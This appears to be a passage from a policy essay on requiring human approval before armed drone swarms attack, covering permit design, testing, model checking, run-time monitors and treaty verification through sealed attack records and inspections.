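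Permits can also cause trouble if they stay valid after they are used. In an early version of the coastal simulation, an approval lasted several seconds, and the software issued a new mission to the nearest drone each time the sensors detected the intruder again. The nearest drone changed as the intruder moved, so both drones received the task, flew to the same point and collided. The researchers fixed this by assigning each target only once. With armed drones, the same fault could lead to two strikes on a single approval.

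### Testing whether weapons refuse

According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), the 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 already required rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic tests, before a weapon entered service. But a trial in which drones hit their targets shows little about whether they would attack without valid authorisation. Testers also need to send authorisations that are too broad, out of date, already used or issued to another drone, and check whether any weapon attacks.

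Simulation makes such tests easy to repeat. Borghoff and colleagues ran 20 simulations in which the supervisor refused approval. The software reported a confirmed threat 43 times per run on average and never launched a mission. The researchers calculated that 20 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. Commanders could also use these runs for the rehearsals that Devitt wants them to hold before they sign their orders.

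Simulated radios and sensors tend to work better than real ones. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 recent research papers on swarms and found that only 8% included any outdoor experiment and only 1% included flights of more than three drones.

Tests also need to include partly broken drones. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) recounts a study in which a robot with stuck wheels did more harm to its swarm than one that had failed completely. Its other functions still worked, so the other robots stayed close to it, which kept the whole group from moving. An armed drone with a working radio and a broken camera might similarly hold a permit that it can never use, or report targets that are not there.

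### Model checking and the number of cases

Model checking uses a program to examine every situation that a simplified model of a system can reach, whereas simulation only samples what the system might do. The program looks for situations that break a stated rule, such as "no drone attacks without a valid permit". If it finds one, it lists the steps that lead there. The survey *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) found that researchers mostly describe robots as sets of states with transitions between them, and usually examine these descriptions with model checking.

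Checking every combination of states becomes impractical as the number of drones grows. If each drone is always in one of five states (searching, tracking, waiting for approval, attacking or returning), two drones have 25 combinations, three have 125, and twenty have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion. A computer that checked a million combinations a second would need about three years to check them all. If each drone can also either hold a permit or not, it has ten states, and the same computer would need about three million years.

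If the drones are interchangeable, only the number in each state matters, and the 95 trillion combinations reduce to 10,626. Real drones are rarely interchangeable, because one is near the village and another has the permit for the north half of the valley. Designers can also shrink the problem by keeping permits few and simple.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026) show the limits of current methods for checking drones that learned to cooperate in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They could not check the drones' neural networks directly, so they trained decision trees (branching sets of yes-or-no questions) to imitate them. For five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. The researchers then checked for collisions between pairs of drones rather than across the whole group at once.

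| Simulated drones | States | Time to build and check the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 142,000 | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 1.28 million | 52 minutes |
| 7 | 9.87 million | 3 hours 46 minutes |

With five drones, the estimated chance of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. But the drones moved on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, and with more than seven or eight drones the method would need to split the group. The result also isn't a proof about the networks themselves, because the only mathematical bound that carries over from the trees is a collision chance of at most 420%, and no probability can exceed 100%. Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran 10,000 simulated missions with the original networks, and drones collided in 0.2% of them.

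Other researchers have tried to prove that a rule holds for any number of robots. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses the example of a robot swarm of unknown size that attacks a position defended by a cannon. Sometimes, proving a rule for groups up to a certain size is enough to prove it for all larger groups, but *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) notes that such a threshold may not exist. Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017), in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, proved that for simple robots moving at their own pace around rings of any size, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the robots are safe, however fast the computer.

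Checking the permit rules seems more promising than checking the whole swarm, because the rules concern who holds which permit and how many attacks remain, and do not depend on how a neural network recognises trucks. *TraceFix* (2026) applied model checking to the rules by which software agents coordinate their work. The models had between 30 and 7.7 million states, and each check took under a minute. A similar check could show that no sequence of messages lets a third drone attack on a permit for two, but it could not show that the first two attacked the right vehicles.

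### Monitors that stop a swarm in action

A run-time monitor tracks the real system and intervenes when the system is about to exceed its limits. This avoids the problem of numbers, because the monitor has to check only what is happening now.

Phillips and colleagues tested an automatic safeguard against collisions on eight real drones outdoors. Every half second, each drone calculated the space it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. If two of these spaces overlapped, the drones braked and hovered. When the researchers ordered all eight to fly to the same point, none collided, although only about 60% of their messages arrived. This is partly because each drone sends eight messages in four seconds. If losses were independent, all eight would be lost only about once in 1,500 times. The true safety margin is smaller, because real losses often come in bursts and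 the last messages would arrive too late for a drone to brake.

The researchers calculated that each drone's processor could handle checks for up to 3,968 drones, but the radio network would be overloaded well before that. Stopping is also easy for drones that can hover. A monitor for armed drones would also have to prevent them from firing, and a glide bomb can't hover.

A monitor also has to be very reliable. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) calculates that, to keep hazardous failures below one in ten million flight hours, a separate hardware monitor must have a coverage above 99.91%, meaning it misses fewer than about nine dangerous faults in 10,000. The figure comes from a mathematical model and has not yet been tested on hardware. It also applies only to safe flight, where a fault is fairly easy to define, and no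 one has a comparable figure for detecting an attack on the wrong truck.

Monitoring each drone separately is not enough, because a group can break a rule that every member obeys. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of surveillance swarms whose orders prohibited them from completing a targeting chain. Detecting, classifying, locating and reporting a target were divided among the drones so that none did more than one step. Each drone's own monitor detected no violation, but a monitor that combined their reports detected one and identified the drones involved. It could assess a simulated swarm of 1,000 in just over a millisecond.

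The combined monitor also reports "unknown" when evidence is missing, instead of assuming that the rules were followed. The researchers simulated 500 missions that broke the rules and deleted one relevant report from each. A simpler central monitor wrongly cleared all 500, while theirs cleared none. Their design assumes that machines may fail to report but never send false reports, so a drone with tampered software could still mislead it.

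An armed swarm would have to treat "unknown" as a refusal, as it would an unanswered request for approval. Commanders would be under pressure to let drones attack on "unknown" during heavy jamming, so changing the setting that allows this should itself require a signed permit from someone senior to the officer running the mission.

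## Checking whether other states comply

A military can open its own drones and test whether they wait for a signed permit. Other states see those drones only from outside, so they cannot tell whether the drones wait. Engineers could remove this requirement with one software update and restore it with another before inspectors arrive. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) points out that a state could make such a change across a whole force far more easily than it could build extra missiles.

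Nuclear inspectors have solved a problem that looks similar. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from the outside, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The paper argues that there is no comparable test for AI systems.

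Networks make compliance even harder to check because, as Sauer notes, the parts of an autonomous weapon may be far apart. The software that waits for an officer's approval might run on a server hundreds of kilometres from the drones, so inspectors could dismantle every drone without seeing it.

### Three claims a state might have to prove

A state that other governments suspect of breaking the rule could try to prove any of these claims:

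- Its weapons cannot chain decisions to attack.
- They did not do so in a particular attack.
- Its forces have orders and training not to let them.

Proof that the weapons cannot act on each other's decisions would reassure a rival most, because it would also apply to future attacks, but it is nearly impossible to provide. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, writes that even if a state let inspectors read its control software, it could load a different version soon afterwards. A physical limit would be more convincing. A drone with no radio cannot take orders from another machine, though an officer could not call it off either.

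Records can show what happened in a particular attack, but not what will happen in the next one. Manuals, exercises and staffing are evidence of what an army intends, but an army that is losing may ignore its manuals.

### Sealed records of each attack

The most detailed proposal gives up on proof in advance and checks attacks afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, imagine a treaty under which a person must select every target and start every attack. That is stricter than a rule about one weapon directing another, but the method could serve both. It would work like this:

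1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The state keeps this record. Software computes a hash of it, a short code that acts as a digital fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the record would change the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
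3. A monitoring device stores the hash and the time of the attack command. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its design is open to everyone.
4. A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot and stores its time, with a hash of the weapon's own data. The console then sends its hash to the weapon's box, as evidence that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors from a treaty body visit periodically, check that the boxes work and copy the hashes.
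6. If there is good evidence of a breach, the treaty body asks the state for the original record, computes its hash and compares the result with the copy it already holds.

The treaty body would hold only meaningless strings of characters until it asked for a record, so an enemy would learn nothing useful from a leak. In Altmann's later version, the state could hand over the record months after the attack, when it no longer affects the fighting. He expects a delay of not much more than a year. He also thinks the extra cost would be negligible, because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

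Altmann would let the treaty body check the records of attacks chosen at random, as well as those that prompted a complaint. Suppose a state makes 10,000 drone attacks in a year, and 1% of them had no human approval. A random check of 100 records would include at least one of these unapproved attacks about 63% of the time, and a check of 300 would do so about 95% of the time. A fairly small team could therefore detect occasional breaches, provided the state recorded every attack honestly.

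Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a command was a particular person's act. A state could pay someone to sit at a console and press the button whenever a computer prompted them to. The video would at least show how long that person looked at each target, which a signature alone would not. A state could also hide some weapons and never fit them with glass boxes. Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating systematically and test the boxes and their communication with the treaty body.

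### When one attack leaves many records

The scheme connects one console to one weapon, but the attack on the truck involved three machines. The attack drone's record would show that it received an order, but to find out whether a person was behind that order, investigators would also need the scout's picture, the computer's reasons for choosing that drone, and any approval by an officer. Each machine should therefore record the hash of the message that made it act. Investigators could then work backwards from the explosion until they reached a human approval or a machine that had acted without one. If the officer had approved a mission envelope, they would reach a permit signed before launch.

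The clocks in the console and the weapon may show different times. In Gubrud and Altmann's design, the console sends its hash to the weapon only after the attack, so the time stamps have to show that the command came before the shot. A cheap quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day. After a week without satellite time, two such clocks could differ by 24 seconds, longer than Southern's operators took to approve an attack. The time stamps could then place a genuine approval after the shot or a forged one before it.

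A small change would remove most of this problem. The console could send the hash of the approval with the order, and the weapon's glass box could seal that hash into its own record at the moment of firing. Because the hash could not exist before the approval, the record would show that the approval came before the firing, even if the clocks were wrong. Investigators would still need accurate clocks to tell whether the approval had expired.

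Many attack drones also destroy themselves, along with anything they have recorded. Altmann proposes that such weapons send their data to the control station just before impact and store both hashes there. This fails when the link is down, which is also when a military has most reason to let its weapons act alone. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. The article notes that such attacks may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

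Drones could store copies of their records on neighbouring drones. If each neighbour has a 30% chance of returning, and their losses are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 66% with three copies and 97% with ten. The hash is tiny, but it cannot replace a lost record, so the drones would have to exchange pictures too, possibly under jamming.

A treaty would also have to settle how to treat missing records. If a state could blame every gap on battle damage, it would delete its most embarrassing records first. Glass boxes could number each shot so that gaps are visible, and the treaty could require states to explain an unusually high share of missing records.

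Checking compliance is harder still when the weapons belong to different allies. In the town case, A's drone sent the order and B's munition carried it out. If A released its record and B refused, investigators would know what the drone had sent but not whether anyone in B had seen it. Both states would need a duty to disclose, and both records would need to have the same identifier.

### Other ways to detect a breach

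| Method | What it could detect | What it exposes | How a state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting hardware | Radios, processors and weapon releases | Parts of the design | Fit different parts later |
| Inspecting code | A path from another machine's message to the trigger | Targeting methods, and weaknesses a hacker could use | Update the software after the visit |
| Observing exercises | Procedures and the number of people who approve attacks | Tactics | Stage a special exercise |
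| Monitoring radio traffic | Messages between machines just before an attack | The observer's ability to listen, if it publishes the evidence | Encrypt everything and send dummy messages |
| Timing attacks | Reactions too fast for a person | The quality of the observer's sensors | Program a delay |
| Whistleblowers | Secret orders and disabled gates | Anything the insider knows | Tell few people, and threaten them |
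| Examining wreckage | Logs, software and missing parts | The design, to whoever finds the drone | Encrypt the data or make the drone destroy itself |

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that inspectors examine only the relevant parts of a weapon's code, such as the software that releases the weapon. A short "checkpoint" program would guard this software. It might accept target coordinates from an AI but accept a command to fire only from a human source. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that engineers may be unable to divide the software of existing weapons in this way, and that more openness increases the risk of hacking.

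In a network, a weapon's checkpoint would not be enough to show whether a human authorises its attacks. Suppose a drone fires only on orders signed with a certain key. Inspectors could confirm this by reading the checkpoint, but they could not tell from the drone whether an officer or a computer holds the key, so they would have to inspect the headquarters too.

Inspectors could check whether a state has changed the code since their last visit by comparing its hash with one they kept from the approved version. A military that updated its software every week would set off an alarm every week, and inspectors would soon stop treating alarms as suspicious. Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor that monitors the faint radio waves electronics give off while running code. In research funded by DARPA, a similar method detected malware more than 99% of the time. But worn circuits, power lines and jammers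 can alter these emissions, so false alarms seem likely in a war. Neither method would detect an officer giving the signing key to a computer, because nothing on the drone would change.

Looking for AI chips is less intrusive but reveals little about whether one weapon is directing another. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence that a drone cannot operate autonomously. But a drone without one could still follow attack orders from another machine, and any processor can do the simple arithmetic needed to divide targets by auction.

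Observers can gather timing evidence without the suspected state's cooperation. Kallenborn suggests looking for drones that react faster than people can. Altmann adds another sign, a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a plausible number of operators could control. However, observers rarely know when a drone first detected its target. Even a half-second reaction may be legal under a mission envelope, because an officer may have approved the attack an hour earlier.

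A fixed minimum time for human decisions would make evidence of compliance clearer. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that US law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. Any faster attack would need an explanation. A state could get round this by programming a six-second pause with nobody at the console, but it would lose some of the speed that made cheating attractive.

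Observers at an exercise can see whether an army has enough people to do what it promises. If a force practised with only two approvers on a network that sends twenty requests a minute, observers could reasonably conclude that the force did not expect people to consider every request. A state could bring in extra approvers for the observers' visit, but it would have to train them first.

Ukraine and Russia have both built more than a million drones and lose many of them, so there is plenty of wreckage. Kallenborn notes that recovered drones may contain flight logs, images and video, although sophisticated military models may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. The side that finds a drone also has a motive to fake its log. The glass boxes would help with this, because if the log's hash matched one the treaty body had already received, neither side could have altered the log.

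Insiders may be the best source on secret orders. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, lists whistleblower protection among four ways to verify what AI developers do. Gubrud and Altmann would also legally require soldiers and citizens to report violations. One engineer who had removed an authorisation gate could reveal more than months of intercepted radio traffic, but would risk prison in many countries.

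### How other treaties do it

Chemical and nuclear inspectors mostly check places and materials. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear sites, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Chemical inspectors can also take samples and test them for traces of a chemical agent. An approval gate leaves no such traces, and the equipment inspectors would need to check might be a laptop.

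*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recounts that even the IAEA's earlier safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, though the programmes were all discovered or ended before they produced a weapon. The glass boxes have the same weakness, because they can record only the weapons that a state has registered.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise "challenge" inspection of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that none has ever taken place. Perhaps the threat of inspection is enough to deter violations, or perhaps governments are reluctant to accuse each other formally. If they are reluctant, records that can be inspected only after a complaint might never be inspected, which is a good reason to add random checks.

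The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions have no inspectors. Members must report on the stocks they are destroying, and a network of campaigners publishes the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, which Gubrud and Altmann describe as the de facto verification mechanism. This works partly because the weapons are illegal, so a newly laid mine is evidence of a breach. A drone found in a field may be legal, and any breach would be a failure to get human approval for its use.

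Scharre and Lamberth point out that complete bans on a weapon have tended to last, while rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances but not others collapsed in wartime. Early limits on submarines and on bombing from the air are examples of rules that collapsed. A rule that lets weapons direct one another only after human approval would also allow a weapon's use in some circumstances but not others.

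A treaty with strong inspections would also go against the recent trend. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 40% of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

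### Whether an unverifiable rule is worth having

Altmann argues against relying on trust because a state that secretly keeps a forbidden weapon could defeat a more honest rival, so even states that meant to comply have reason to cheat first. Verification also matters in domestic politics. The US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, and doubts about verification were a major point when it rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999. Altmann adds that opponents of arms control sometimes use such doubts as a pretext.

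The Biological Weapons Convention seems to justify the worry about compliance. It has no formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says it was notoriously violated. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Economist that limits on autonomous weapons would be "extremely hard to verify using traditional arms-control techniques", according to Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war*.

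Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect several rules that nobody inspects, including the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. The same is true of much of IHL. No inspector checks whether a commander weighed civilian harm properly before an attack, yet few people would abolish the proportionality rule for that reason.

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to restrict it. Removing an approval gate would help an army much more in some situations than in others. In a slow search for trucks, it might save 15 seconds per attack, which is hardly enough to justify risking a scandal. Under heavy jamming, it might determine whether the drones can attack at all. Without inspections, armies would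 therefore probably follow the rule in the first situation and break it in the second, unless it allowed narrow mission envelopes for drones that lose contact.

Scharre and Lamberth also argue that fear of retaliation restrains armies in war more than law does. Germany used poison gas in the Second World War, but never against powers that could reply in kind. This restraint depends on the victim being able to detect the violation. Soldiers know when an enemy uses gas, but they may never learn whether an officer approved the drone that hit them.

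States also have a reason to comply whatever their enemies do. Requiring human approval reduces the risk that a state's own machines will shoot down its aircraft or start a war by accident. A state therefore benefits from keeping the requirement even if a rival drops it, and benefits much more than it would from secretly giving up missiles that its rival kept. This makes an approval rule more likely than most arms limits to survive without inspection, though the benefit will not persuade a general who thinks the rule is causing his side to lose a war.

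Wan and colleagues favour a treaty among willing states, modelled on the one that banned cluster munitions. They count 111 states that signed that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Wan and colleagues believe it has nevertheless damaged the reputation of states that use cluster munitions. That may be so, but the damage was evidently not enough to stop Russia and Ukraine from using them in a major war.

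### Voluntary steps

States need not wait for a treaty to check compliance, and the CCW's members have still not agreed to negotiate one (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig 2025), a study of nuclear arms control and space security for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a state could set out to prove its own compliance to the world. The state would publish a detailed protocol, rely on open data rather than intelligence, and perhaps invite independent observers.

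To test approval gates, the observers could pick twenty drones at random from a base and send them attack orders that no officer had approved. If none of the drones acted, the observers would know that those drones had working gates that day. Because the observers would choose the drones, the state would find it harder to prepare a few special ones, but it could still remove the gates the following week.

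Altmann suggests that states could also deposit hashes of their attack records with a trusted intermediary before any treaty exists. A state facing a false accusation could then release the record, and the intermediary could confirm it was genuine. States would release the records that cleared them and withhold the others, but refusing to release a record would be informative if everyone knew it existed.

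Other measures are easier but provide weaker evidence of compliance. The 2026 REAIM conference, part of a series on the responsible military use of AI, recommended that militaries document how they make decisions when they use automated weapons, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*. Governments can also declare their policies. For example, Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that the Trump administration reaffirmed the policy of human control over nuclear weapons in May 2026. Nobody inspects whether the United States keeps that commitment, but American officers and legislators can cite it if a later government wants to abandon the policy.

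Countries that import weapons have more direct leverage. A brief on Africa from The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, says that buyers often cannot independently check the software functions that shape targeting. It recommends writing conditions into purchase contracts and building regional centres to test whether weapons meet them. A buyer could refuse to pay until a swarm had ignored unapproved orders in a test, and could require a new test after every update. Such contracts would not constrain states that build their own drones.

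GIGA, a German research institute, considers existing voluntary measures clearly insufficient without treaty obligations and verification. Such measures also conflict with secrecy, as formal inspections do. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks argues that every additional assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while protecting that information leaves doubts. For instance, a sharper video of an approved attack is better evidence that the officer could see the target, but it also shows an enemy how well the drone's camera works. States could start by sharing records from exercises that use old cameras and dummy targets, then decide whether to share any from a war.
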